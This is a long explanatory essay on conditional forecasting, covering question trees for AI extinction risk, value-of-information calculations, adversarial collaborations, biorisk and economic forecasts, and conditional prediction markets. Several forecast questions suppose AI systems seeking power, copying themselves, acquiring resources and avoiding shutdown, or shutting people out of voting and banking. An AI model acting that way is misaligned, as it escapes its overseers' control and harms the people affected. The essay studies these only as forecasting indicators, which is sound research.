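In a conditional tree, a forecaster starts with the overall probability of some distant outcome, the ultimate question, rather than calculating it last as in a chain of conditional probabilities. The forecaster then says how that probability would change if certain nearer events happened. They don't need to list every route to the outcome, because the initial estimate should already cover all of them.

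McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute tried the method on AI risk between May 2022 and October 2023 (*Conditional Trees*, 2024). Their ultimate question was whether AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and they counted fewer than 5,000 survivors as extinction. The answer would come too late to act on, so they looked for events in the next few decades that would be most informative about it. They thought forecasting research had put far more effort into finding accurate forecasters than into choosing what to ask them.

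### From an interview to a question

The researchers interviewed 21 experts on AI or existential risk and three superforecasters, for about an hour each. They began by asking for the probability of extinction by 2100. In their guide for interviewers, they warn that people often give a conditional answer, such as "if we do nothing from now on, it's very likely", and tell interviewers not to accept it. The same ambiguity causes a lot of trouble in published timelines, but an interviewer can remove it by asking one more question.

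The interviewee then brainstormed events that were at least 10% likely to happen by an early date, usually 2030, and would greatly raise their probability of extinction. They picked the best one and gave a new probability of extinction, assuming it had happened. They did the same for two later dates, originally 2050 and 2070, so the tree followed one path of increasingly strong warning signs. The interviewers soon let people choose their own dates, because the original ones made little sense to experts who expected powerful AI much sooner. When people already thought extinction very likely, the interviewers sometimes asked for reassuring events instead.

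Experts' ideas were usually too vague to forecast. One expert imagined a "warning shot" in which AI takes away many people's control over their own lives, as if they were on a blacklist, and the response is inadequate. A team of question writers turned this into a list of measurable conditions, any one of which would be enough. For example, AI systems in some country might stop at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election, or freeze the assets of at least 1% of the population for over a year. The summary of the finished question doesn't mention the inadequate response, although a freeze that lasts over a year would suggest one.

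The interviews produced 75 questions. Eight superforecasters first spent about a minute on each, and the researchers used these judgements to choose which questions deserved more time. In the main surveys, the superforecasters spent about 20 minutes on each of 13 questions from the interviews and 10 popular AI questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold. Eleven experts also rated a few questions each.

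### Value of information

For each indicator, the raters gave three probabilities: P(U), their current probability for the ultimate question; P(c), the chance that the indicator event happens; and P(U | c), their probability for the ultimate question if it does. The law of total probability then fixes the fourth:

P(U | not c) = (P(U) − P(c) × P(U | c)) / (1 − P(c))

The value of information (VOI) is the size of the change that a forecaster expects from learning the answer. McCaslin and colleagues measure each change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For a yes-or-no question, the divergence between a new probability p and an old one q is

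D(p, q) = p × ln(p/q) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

This is zero if the probability doesn't change and grows as p moves away from q. The VOI weights the two possible changes by their likelihood:

VOI = P(c) × D(P(U | c), P(U)) + P(not c) × D(P(U | not c), P(U))

Someone who is almost certain about the ultimate question can't expect to learn much from anything, so their VOI is always tiny. To compare people fairly, McCaslin and colleagues divide by the most that the forecaster could learn, which is the value of being told the answer to the ultimate question itself:

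Maximum VOI = −P(U) × ln P(U) − (1 − P(U)) × ln(1 − P(U))

The result is the percentage of maximum VOI, or the share of a forecaster's uncertainty that they expect the indicator to remove.

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, gives figures for a worried forecaster whose probability of an AI catastrophe is 25%. A piece of good news has a 20% chance of arriving. It would lower the forecaster's probability to 6.2%, and its absence would raise it to 29.7%. The divergence is 0.123 in the first case and 0.0057 in the second, so the VOI is 0.2 × 0.123 + 0.8 × 0.0057 = 0.029. The maximum VOI for someone at 25% is 0.562, so the indicator scores 5.2% of the maximum, even though the good news would cut the forecaster's estimate by three quarters.

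Suppose the same forecaster considers an event that would raise their probability from 25% to 95% but has only a one in a thousand chance of happening. The divergence if it happens is about nine times as large as for the good news, but it is weighted by that small chance, so the indicator scores only 0.2%. The forecaster will almost certainly learn only that the event didn't happen, which they already expected.

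However, what counts as very unlikely depends on the ultimate question, and a rare event is a good indicator if much of the risk lies in futures where it happens. One superforecaster gave a 0.5% chance that AI would shut large numbers of people out of activities such as voting and banking by 2030, and would have raised their probability of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it did. That indicator scored 25% of the maximum because half of the extinction risk the forecaster saw lay in futures where this event happened first (0.5% × 10% = 0.05%, half of 0.1%).

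A fairly likely event can also have no value as an indicator if it wouldn't change the forecaster's probability of catastrophe. In an example from the Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab* data, a participant with the alias Eve gave a 15% chance of serious AI-driven cyberattacks by 2030, but a 3% chance of catastrophe whether or not they happened.

### What the ratings showed

Among questions due by 2030, the average score with the superforecasters was nine times as high for those from the interviews as for the popular platform questions (p = .025). For questions due between 2050 and 2070, the ratio was eleven, but the difference wasn't statistically significant (p = .10). The table shows average scores for some of the questions.

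| Indicator | Due | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people and the response is ineffective | 2050 | 6.34% | Not asked |
| AI shuts many people out of voting, money, housing or the internet | 2030 | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years | 2030 | 1.68% | 0.64% |
| Developers shut down an expensive AI because it seeks power | 2050 | 1.59% | 3.00% |
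| Experts judge that extinction-level pathogens will be feasible and cheap | 2030 | 1.37% | 0.18% |
| Heavy investment in AI, with poor signs on safety | 2070 | 0.54% | 10.19% |
| No AGI exists that is both capable and aligned | 2070 | 0.37% | 14.71% |
| OpenAI announces that it has solved superintelligence alignment (best platform question) | 2027 | 0.28% | Not asked |

The ninefold advantage is less impressive than it sounds, because people on forecasting sites mostly choose questions that are interesting in themselves, and a deliberate search for good indicators ought to find better ones. Most of the interview questions in the comparison had also been selected for high scores, while the researchers chose the platform questions mainly for their popularity. Two interview questions picked at random from the bottom half of the filtering round scored 0.26% and 0.02%, no better than the best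 platform questions. The interviews alone may therefore produce ordinary questions, and much of the advantage may come from picking the best of 75.

The averages also depend heavily on individual forecasters. One forecaster scored a question at 25%, which accounts for most of its 3.55% average; the other seven averaged about 0.5%. Without that answer, the ninefold advantage would fall to about sixfold. The top-scoring question also ranks first because of one person with a strong opinion.

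The best indicator would remove only about 6% of the superforecasters' uncertainty, and it isn't due until 2050. The best one due by 2030 would remove less than 4%. The experts expected to learn more, but mainly from later questions. Their average score was 0.63% for questions due by 2030 and 5.9% for later ones, a significant difference despite the small sample (p = .043). Their two highest scores were for questions due in 2070. If superhuman AI arrives when the forecasters at the AI Futures Project expect, those answers will come decades too late to be useful.

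The two groups sometimes interpreted the same event in opposite ways. The experts thought extinction would be about 1.5 times as likely if there was no aligned AGI by 2070, presumably because they imagined a world with only unaligned AGI. The superforecasters thought it would be a fifth less likely. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters took "no aligned AGI" to mean that there was probably no AGI at all. The question covers both possibilities, one of which raises the risk while the other lowers it, and its score doesn't show which one a rater had in mind.

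Several indicators together would be more informative. Seven of the superforecasters gave probabilities for all 16 combinations of four leading questions: the lockout from public life, the cheap pathogens, the million deaths and the power-seeking AI. Their average probability of extinction was 0.94%, rising to about 10% if all four events happened and falling to about 0.3% if none did. This is the only complete tree in the study, because the experts never rated the combinations.

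The same exercise showed that the starting estimate was unstable. The superforecasters' average was 0.25% in the main survey but nearly four times as high several months later, because two of them had roughly quadrupled their estimates. This increase was larger than the change most of the indicators would have produced. McCaslin and colleagues think the cause may have been events in the intervening months or the effort of thinking through the combinations.

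### Small samples, snap judgements and missing causes

With four to eight people rating each question, no two questions differed by a statistically significant amount, and the ranking in the table could easily change with another group of raters. The institute's funders and contacts recommended the experts, most of whom thought the risk was above 10%, while all the superforecasters who rated the questions thought it was below 1%. Nobody can tell from this study whether the groups rated questions differently because one was better at forecasting or because they already disagreed about the risk.

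The one-minute filtering round was especially weak for the experts. Because their time was scarce, five colleagues who knew their views ranked the questions for them. For the 2030 questions, the colleagues' ranking correlated negatively with the experts' own ratings. A question about AI making purchases by itself, which the researchers had picked at random from the bottom half, came second among the experts' 2030 questions. The best questions for this group may well be among the 62 that never reached the main surveys.

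People also find conditional forecasting hard. Some raters initially gave answers that made extinction together with the indicator event more likely than extinction alone, which is impossible, and were asked to try again. Consistent answers may still be wrong, and McCaslin and colleagues concede that there is little evidence that people can forecast accurately decades ahead or make good conditional forecasts.

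The method is also labor-intensive. It took more than 20 interviews and a team of question writers, and experts who were happy to talk for an hour were much less willing to rate questions afterwards. McCaslin and colleagues recommend writing only one or two questions per interview in future. Resolving the questions will take more work, because several depend on the verdict of an expert panel that someone will have to assemble.

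The links in a tree need not be causal. The experts' answers implied that extinction was more than twice as likely if AI shut people out of public life than if it didn't. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary found this surprising and pointed out that such a warning might frighten governments into acting, which would reduce the risk. The institute replied that very few experts had rated the question, and that they might not expect this kind of incident to provoke a useful response. It added that worried participants in another of its studies thought a series of incidents with many deaths would lower the risk, mostly for the reason the reader gave.

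An event can be evidence of danger and also prompt people to reduce that danger, and P(U | c) combines the two effects. A government can therefore use a high-scoring indicator as a warning sign without knowing whether preventing the event would make anyone safer. Commercial tools have begun to separate warning signs from causes. FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios*, the documentation for an automated forecasting service, directs users to a different function if they control the condition, because that is a causal question.

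### Worried and unworried forecasters look for a crux

The study in which people expected deaths to lower the risk was an adversarial collaboration, a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Rosenberg and colleagues ran it in April and May 2023 with 11 "concerned" participants, all experts, and 11 "sceptics", nine of them superforecasters and two of them experts. Their ultimate question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting a million years, by 2100.

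Over eight weeks of reading, forecasting and arguing, the median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. The two groups barely converged, with the sceptics' median estimate rising from 0.10% to 0.12% and the concerned group's falling from 25% to 20%. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three did so in response to news rather than the sceptics' arguments. They cited the attention that policymakers and the public had begun to pay to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

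This was the second such attempt. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier tournament in which specialists and superforecasters discussed threats to humanity for four months. Although they had incentives to share their best arguments, neither group changed the other's views much. Such stubbornness also occurs in other fields. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations, about 34% reported that someone had changed their beliefs, 24% reported no change and 41% said it was complicated.

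The participants also looked for cruxes, nearer-term questions whose answers would change people's minds about the ultimate question. The best crux for narrowing the disagreement was whether METR or a similar group would find, before 2030, that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments but would respond to a demonstration. The concerned participants would be somewhat reassured by the absence of such a finding, because AI would have advanced for years without showing these abilities. For the median pair of one sceptic and one concerned participant, learning the answer would narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to an expected 21.5, a reduction of about 5%.

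Good cruxes are hard to find for a mathematical reason. Suppose a worried person at 20% and a sceptic at 0.1% both give an indicator a 50% chance. The worried person would move to 30% if it happened and 10% if it didn't, and the sceptic would move to 0.2% or zero. The gap between them, now 19.9 points, would become either 29.8 or 10 points, which still averages 19.9. The same is true whenever two consistent forecasters agree on how likely an indicator is, because each person's present forecast is the average of their possible future ones. The expected gap can grow if some outcome would reverse which forecaster is more worried, but it can't shrink.

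Two people can therefore expect an indicator to bring their forecasts closer only if they disagree about whether it will happen. Rosenberg and colleagues report that in the earlier tournament, experts and superforecasters often agreed about short-term developments in AI while disagreeing about extinction. With so little disagreement about what will happen before 2030, we should expect a small figure like 5%. A longer search would probably not have found a much better crux.

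The questions that mattered most to the concerned participants were about alignment and alignment research, while those that mattered most to the sceptics were about lethal technologies and demonstrations of harmful power-seeking. Neither group expected to learn much from AI's near-term economic effects or from most measures of capability, although these are among the most popular topics in AI forecasting.

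Much of the disagreement was about timing. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform humans at over 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100 (median 88% for the concerned group and 90% for the sceptics). But the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Over the next thousand years, the concerned group gave a 40% chance of at least one of several very bad outcomes from AI, including a collapse in human wellbeing, and the sceptics gave 30%. People with fairly similar long-run fears can therefore give estimates 200 times apart when the question stops at 2100, although the thousand-year question also covered outcomes milder than extinction.

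Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that the groups understood each other's arguments well. But a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the sceptics' account of the concerned group's position omitted that group's own first point, that survival requires many things to go right. This is the same disagreement Soares had with Carlsmith over whether the chain should lead to catastrophe or to survival, and no question about events before 2030 is likely to settle it.

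One of the most informative cruxes for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk. This makes sense, because if people whose judgement you trust change their minds, they have probably learned something. But the question doesn't specify what they might learn, so a government couldn't use it to decide what to monitor. A high score indicates only that the answer would change someone's forecast.

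### Trees as a picture of someone's model

Question trees can be useful even if no single indicator is decisive. In *Conditional Forecasting as Model Parameterization*, an essay on joint work with Rajashree Agrawal, Molly (2025) argues that conditional questions reveal the model behind a forecast. Experts know more than superforecasters about their own subjects but are worse at turning that knowledge into probabilities. Asking an expert for a single number leaves out most of what they know. Asking what would change the number, and then what would change those answers, gradually shows how the expert thinks.

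Answering the conditional questions can also change an expert's forecast. In Molly's example, an expert starts at 10%, considers a related event and finds that the answers imply 13%. This would happen if the event had a 30% chance and the expert's probability was 25% with it and 8% without it, since 0.3 × 0.25 + 0.7 × 0.08 is about 0.13. Molly treats the inconsistency as useful because it shows that the event made the expert think again. McCaslin and colleagues' surveys can't detect it in the same way, because they calculate the probability without the event from the expert's other three answers instead of asking for it, so the total always equals the original forecast.

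People can compare two maps to see whether they disagree about how likely an event is, how much it matters, or whether it belongs on the map. Molly's main doubt about the institute's approach is that people who disagree often think in different basic concepts, which the essay calls "primitives". Arjun, for example, might think in terms of the general competence of institutions, so two questions about how governments handle two crises are nearly the same to him. Bernice thinks about each crisis separately and needs both questions, so no single short list would suit them equally well.

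In principle, a shared tree could still represent both Arjun and Bernice if each gave a probability for every combination of answers. Arjun's numbers would then show a strong correlation between the two crises. But the number of combinations doubles with every question. Four questions give 16, which McCaslin and colleagues already considered too laborious to ask of their experts, and ten give 1,024. Somebody therefore has to cut the list of questions, and they will naturally keep the ones that fit their own way of thinking.

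Readers can't tell how much two indicators overlap unless forecasters also rate them in combination. Rosenberg and colleagues' participants rated each crux separately, so we don't know how they would react if several happened at once. Adding up the separate effects would count the same evidence twice whenever two events had the same cause. Critics of the 2043 essay made a similar complaint about its ten steps.

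As a remedy, Molly proposes that people forecast on each other's trees and then discuss where they differ. This seems better than forcing everyone to use one tree, and it would have suited the adversarial collaboration, where the two groups cared about different questions. But it takes more time, and experts were already reluctant to rate a handful of questions.

### Language models and the first answers

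Language models could remove much of the labour. Molly reports an early test at Manifest, a 2023 forecasting event. Half the participants wrote intermediate questions for hard long-range questions, such as what share of the world's married couples will be same-sex in 2050, and the other half rated them by VOI without knowing who had written which. Questions from a version of GPT-3.5 that Molly and Agrawal had trained for the task scored higher on average than the human ones. The test was small and informal, but GPT-3.5 was also far weaker than today's models.

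Since then, researchers have automated the writing of ordinary forecasting questions on a much larger scale. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) generated them from daily news reports and used them to train language models to forecast. Each of those questions stands alone and can be checked against the news. Nobody can check a tree's questions about 2050 this way, so a model that writes them has to rely on human or machine ratings of how informative they are. In *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, Mellers, Yuan and colleagues tested another part of the work by having language models organise a scientific dispute and propose experiments that might settle it.

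Writing questions precisely enough that they can be settled may remain the harder part. Good Judgment's *$1 Trillion into AI, and It Still Can't Ask the Right Questions* argues that the questions language models write still leave too much unclear. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but it also expects the models to improve.

There is little evidence yet on how the indicators will turn out, since most of the early ones are due in 2030. According to You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a September 2025 follow-up to the earlier tournament found that superforecasters had given only a 9.7% chance to AI benchmark results that later occurred. If the superforecasters who rated the trees made the same mistake, their values of P(c) for questions about AI progress were too low, and the scores based on them are out of date.

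The earliest question in the set, due in 2026, shows how a question can fail to capture the development it was meant to track. The expert originally proposed that AI would be helping to develop AI, which has clearly happened. The finished question requires at least two of three things: three academic review articles written entirely by AI in reasonably prominent journals, three commercial apps written entirely by AI, and a survey in which over 70% of leading mechanical engineering authors agree that they couldn't do their current research without AI. The apps almost certainly exist, but journals have little reason to publish reviews with no human author, and somebody would have to run the survey. The question could therefore resolve to no in a year when AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic, which is the development the expert wanted to watch for.

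McCaslin and colleagues propose a better test for 2030, when they could ask the same people for new probabilities of extinction and compare them with the conditional forecasts in the trees. If a forecaster had said that an indicator event would triple their estimate, but the event happened and the estimate stayed the same, their conditional forecast would have been a poor guide to their own beliefs. The institute has also run the method on baseball games, where researchers can check the answers within hours instead of decades.

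## Conditional questions about policies, put to panels and markets

A government can only watch for most of the events in a question tree, but it can choose its own policies. To help it choose, a researcher can ask forecasters how likely some outcome is if the government adopts a policy, and how likely it is if the government doesn't. Futures in which a government acts usually differ in more than the policy from futures in which it doesn't, and the two answers reflect all of those differences. The gap between the answers is therefore usually not the effect of the policy alone, although readers naturally take it that way.

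### Biological risk, with and without safeguards

In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters how likely it was that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. They then asked how the answer would change under 13 assumptions about what language models could do, and under various safeguards. The table gives some of the experts' median answers.

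| What the expert assumes | Annual risk |
|---|---|
| Nothing further (baseline) | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of five teams of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but AI companies prevent users from getting round their models' safeguards, and the law makes DNA-synthesis companies screen customers and orders | 0.4% |

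On these figures, the safeguards remove 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points of risk that the influenza capability adds.

The 1.5% figure soon became harder to interpret. Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. Although the condition was true, the experts' baseline should not necessarily have risen from 0.3% to 1.5%.

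I would be wary of that step, if only because someone who expects no AI to pass a test until 2030 probably imagines that the AI that passes it will be much better at everything else too. When a model passes years early, it partly shows that the test was easier than it looked, which makes the result less alarming.

### Economists under three kinds of AI progress

A condition can also describe a whole course of technical progress. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) described three levels that AI might reach by 2030 and asked for forecasts of the US economy under each. The forecasters included members of the public and, according to Futurism's *Cloudy Forecast*, 69 economists, 52 AI experts and 38 superforecasters.

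In the slow scenario, AI writes literature reviews as well as a capable PhD student and handles half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person a day (Wladawsky-Berger, 2026). In the moderate scenario, it can run semi-autonomous research labs and complete complex projects with oversight. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* describes a rapid scenario in which AI could run a business as well as a competent chief executive, and robots could do nearly all household and industrial tasks faster than people.

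The table combines the economists' average probabilities with their forecasts of labour force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one. The participation figures come from InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it*. The rate in 2025 was 62.6%.

| AI progress by 2030 | Economists' probability | Participation in 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 39% | 59.2% |
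| Moderate | 47% | 57.0% |
| Rapid | 14% | 55.0% |

The forecasts conditional on rapid progress also put annual economic growth at 3.5% and the richest tenth's share of all wealth at 80% for 2050. The unconditional median forecast for growth was 2.5%, still above the 2.0% typical of medium-run official and private baselines.

The scenarios make little difference to the forecasts. Median participation differs by only 4.2 points between slow and rapid progress. Within the rapid scenario, the range from the 10th to the 90th percentile is 45.5% to 61.0%, which includes all three medians. Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) quotes the researchers' finding that only 5.2% of the variance lies between scenarios. The rest comes from uncertainty about how the economy would respond to a given level of AI.

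Readers who think 14% is far too low for rapid progress can therefore substitute their own probabilities without changing the forecast much. Giving the three scenarios probabilities of 10%, 40% and 50% lowers expected participation in 2050 from 57.6% to 56.2%. One reason may be that the scenarios describe AI in 2030 but the forecast is for 2050, when a slow start might no longer matter. The economists also expected that, in the rapid scenario, a job retraining policy would raise participation by one percentage point.

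### When the condition fails

Forecasting sites ask conditional questions continuously and score the answers. Metaculus does this with pairs of questions. In an example from its *Introducing Conditional Pairs*, the "parent" question is whether Microsoft's search engine Bing will reach a 5% market share by March 2024, and the "child" question is whether Google's owner Alphabet will be worth less than $1 trillion by 2025. Forecasters put the chance of Alphabet being worth less than $1 trillion at 56% if Bing reached 5% and 44% if it didn't. Metaculus scores only the forecast whose condition came true.

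Conditional prediction markets apply the same rule to trades. A trader might pay 12 cents for a contract that pays a dollar if an outcome occurs, on condition that some other event happens first. If that event doesn't happen, the market voids the contract and returns the 12 cents. Nobody can observe, for example, what Alphabet would have been worth if Bing had done better, so settling the contract anyway would mean relying on somebody's opinion.

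*Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, a newsletter from Manifold, points out that the refund makes unlikely conditions unattractive to traders. If a trader is sure that a 50-cent contract is worth 80 cents, the expected return is 60% if the condition holds. If the condition has only a 5% chance of holding, the expected return falls to 3%, less than the trader would earn in a year from a savings account paying 4%. The wrong price can therefore persist even when somebody knows it is wrong.

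Forecasters who aren't betting money face a similar problem. If each question's condition has a 5% chance of being met, about 95% of their forecasts will never be scored. Their accuracy also takes a long time to judge, because a hundred such questions yield only about five results, too few to show whether events given a 30% chance happen 30% of the time. Some of the most important questions about AI policy, such as what would follow an international halt to training, have similarly unlikely conditions.

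A market can compensate for a condition that is unlikely to be met by raising the payoffs if it is met. *Replication Markets* (2020) describes a project in which traders bet on whether scientific findings would hold up if the studies were repeated, although researchers could repeat only a few. If each study has a 5% chance of selection, the market multiplies the payoffs on selected studies by 20, so a correct bet has the same expected value as if every study were certain to be repeated.

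*Futarchy would be better with combinatorial markets* (2025) proposes replacing refunds with a market on combinations of decision and outcome. Traders would buy contracts such as "the policy passes and unemployment rises", and the contract for whichever combination occurs would pay. Dividing the price of the example contract by the price of "the policy passes" gives the probability that unemployment rises if the policy passes. This avoids voided bets, but a contract on an unlikely combination may still attract few traders.

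### How a helpful policy can look harmful

Even an accurate conditional probability can mislead a government about what to do. Metaculus tells its users that the two events in a conditional pair may be causally related, or that a third factor may cause both. A government's decision is especially likely to share causes with the outcome, because governments often act when they expect trouble.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI will turn out to be dangerous and an 80% chance that it will be manageable. A government is considering emergency safety rules that would halve the risk of a catastrophe in either case. It is much more likely to adopt them if it sees signs of danger.

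| | AI is dangerous (20%) | AI is manageable (80%) |
|---|---|---|
| Risk without the rules | 10% | 1% |
| Risk with the rules | 5% | 0.5% |
| Chance that the government adopts them | 80% | 5% |

The government adopts the rules in 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 20% of all futures. In four fifths of those futures AI is dangerous, so

P(catastrophe | rules) = 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 0.5% = 4.1%

Among the futures without the rules, AI is dangerous in only 5%, so

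P(catastrophe | no rules) = 0.05 × 10% + 0.95 × 1% = 1.45%

A forecaster who understands all of this will correctly report that catastrophe is nearly three times as likely if the government adopts the rules. A minister who reads the two numbers as an effect will reject a policy that halves the risk. The minister needs to know what would happen if the government adopted the rules regardless of the danger, which statisticians write with the word "do":

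P(catastrophe | do(rules)) = 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 0.5% = 1.4%

P(catastrophe | do(no rules)) = 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 1% = 2.8%

The first pair of numbers is the right one for someone who has no say in the decision. For example, an insurer who learns that the government has adopted the rules should become more worried.

The error can also favour a bad policy. *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* gives the example of a proposal to build a half-billion-dollar bronze bull in Times Square. A country would build it only when times were good, so traders would expect prosperity if it went ahead, even though the statue would waste money. A decision may also reveal something about the person making it. In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, Dynomight uses the example of a US no-fly zone over Ukraine. Ordering one would suggest that the president was inclined to take other risks too, so the chance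 of nuclear war given a no-fly zone would include the danger from those risks.

The panel on biological risk partly avoided this problem by having experts compare futures with and without safeguards while assuming the same influenza capability in both. In the example above, forecasts that assume dangerous AI would be 5% with the rules and 10% without, which is the true effect. But a panel can hold fixed only the facts that someone thinks to include. An expert might still suppose that a country that passes a screening law is more careful about laboratories generally, or that it has just had a frightening accident.

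Another solution is to ask directly about the policy's effect. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (2026) asks language models whether some outcome would have risen, fallen or stayed about the same if a country had not adopted a policy that it did adopt. A panel can answer the same kind of question about a future policy, but nobody can score the answer for the future that doesn't happen, which is why markets use ordinary conditional questions.

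### Letting prices guide the decision

The economist Robin Hanson proposed using conditional markets to choose policies. A company could run one market on its share price if it dismisses its chief executive and another on the price if it doesn't, then choose the option with the higher forecast price. Hanson calls the political version futarchy, in which voters decide what they want and traders bet on which policies would achieve it. The attraction is that traders can profit by revealing useful knowledge and lose money if they are merely confident.

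Voided bets weaken this incentive. Othman and Sandholm showed that in some decision markets, a fully informed trader with no stake in the policy can profit by getting a worse option chosen (summarised in *Carroll Mechanisms*, 2026). Suppose everyone knows that policy A has an 80% chance of success, but only one trader knows that B has a 60% chance rather than the 10% its price implies. If the decision-makers choose A, bets on B are void and the trader earns nothing from knowing more about B. So just before the market closes, the trader buys B until its price reaches 60 cents and pushes A's price below that. The decision-makers then choose B, and the trader profits because the losing bets on A are void.

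*Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) explains Chen and co-authors' method for restoring traders' incentive to bet honestly. The decision-makers choose partly at random, giving every option some chance, and the market scales up the payoffs for options that were unlikely to be chosen. Misleading bets on A would then be costly, because A might still be chosen. The random element can be small, so the best-looking option can nearly always be adopted.

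In June 2025 Dynomight revived a different objection, which *Prediction Markets are Confounded* had made ten years earlier, that prices estimate P(outcome | policy) even when the market makes the decision. Dynomight's example has two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. There is a 59% chance that coin B always lands heads; otherwise it always lands tails. Whichever coin has the higher price gets flipped, and bets on the other are void. A is the better coin to flip, but traders will pay more for B. If somebody discovers that B always lands tails, its price will collapse, A will be flipped, and traders who bet on B will get their money back. If B always lands heads, they will win.

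A Manifold user set up this market with a rule that the truth about B would be revealed a day before the close, and traders bid B up to about 90%. Dynomight also proved that changing the payouts cannot fix the problem as long as the market cancels bets below some price. This is because traders' payoffs don't depend on what would have happened in the cancelled cases, so two people who disagree only about those cases will bid the same amount.

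In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson accepts that the coin prices were biased but thinks the problem is avoidable. It arises when new information appears after traders set a price but before somebody makes the decision. Hanson proposes letting insiders trade, announcing the timing of a decision just before making it, and offering "wait" as a separate option when the timing is uncertain. In the safety-rules example, officials who knew that AI was dangerous could trade on that knowledge, which would move the prices towards 5% and 10%.

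*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* replies that a market can create the problem without any outside information. If traders hold scattered clues about whether a crisis is coming, each infers from the approval of a rescue package that the others are worried, so they set a lower price on the future in which it passes. Hanson's remedies seem adequate when a few insiders hold the relevant facts, but weaker for AI risk, where no insider knows how dangerous the technology will be.

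Random decisions would solve the problem in principle, but the result depends on which bets count. If the government in the example decided 5% of cases by coin flip and the market settled all bets as usual, the forecasts would be 3.8% with the rules and 1.5% without, so the rules would still look harmful. If only the bets on coin-flip decisions counted, the forecasts would be the correct 1.4% and 2.8%.

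That second design invites manipulation, according to the same critic. If 1% of decisions were random, a bad contractor could bid up its own price at little risk, because officials would see the price but the bets would almost never count. The critic calculates that the contractor could afford to risk about 160 times the value of the contract. Scaling the payoffs as Chen and co-authors suggest should remove most of this advantage, but traders would then need enough money to cover occasional enormous losses. More fundamentally, no government will decide at random whether to halt frontier AI training, though it might choose at random which companies to inspect first.

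### How accurate and coherent the answers are

*Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, by Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues, reports the best test of a real decision market. In it, 162 social scientists traded on whether 41 published experiments would replicate. The traders knew that the researchers would repeat the 12 studies with the highest prices, the 12 with the lowest and two chosen at random. Of the top 12, 83% replicated, compared with 33% of the bottom 12, so the prices contained useful information. But repeating a study doesn't change whether its finding is true, so the traders didn't have to separate the effect of a decision from the reasons for it.

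Evidence from less tidy settings is weaker. Ford ran conditional markets on which car features would appeal to customers, and the cheaper contracts were far too optimistic. The critic of futarchy suspects that traders took Ford's decision to test a feature as a sign that it was good. Ford may also have cancelled bets on features it never tested, which would explain the same pattern. On Manifold, traders used a decision market to play rock-paper-scissors against a user of the site and won 4–3, about what they could have expected from choosing at random.

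Forecasts of a randomised trial avoid confounding, because chance decides who gets the treatment. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 77 forecasters about a trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Half had only the internet, and half also had language models from mid-2025. The median forecast was that 12% of the internet-only group and 27% of the group with language models would complete all three core tasks. In the trial, 6.6% of the internet-only group (about five people) and 5.2% of the group with language models (about four) completed them.

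The forecasters had therefore expected a large effect, but the trial found none, although a trial with nine successes could easily miss a modest effect. Superforecasters came closest, with forecasts of 8% and 16%, and virologists did worst. These results also suggest caution about the 1.5% figure in the earlier study, because a model could match expert virologists on a written test in April 2025, yet models from that summer gave novices no measurable help in the lab. Today's models are much stronger. The forecasters said they would raise their estimate of outbreak risk to 0.7% if a repeat of the trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it.

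Researchers can test whether forecasts are coherent without waiting for the outcomes. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model's probability for one event, multiplied by its probability for a second event given the first, equalled its probability for both. They counted an error as a failure if it was about as bad as, or worse than, giving two rival parties a combined 110% chance of winning an election. OpenAI's o1-mini failed on 41% of the question sets drawn from forecasting sites and 66% of those drawn from news articles.

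Models that did better on this check also tended to forecast more accurately, with a correlation of 0.92 on the first set of questions and 0.71 on the second. But when Paleka and colleagues adjusted one model's answers to satisfy some of their other checks, its accuracy didn't reliably improve.

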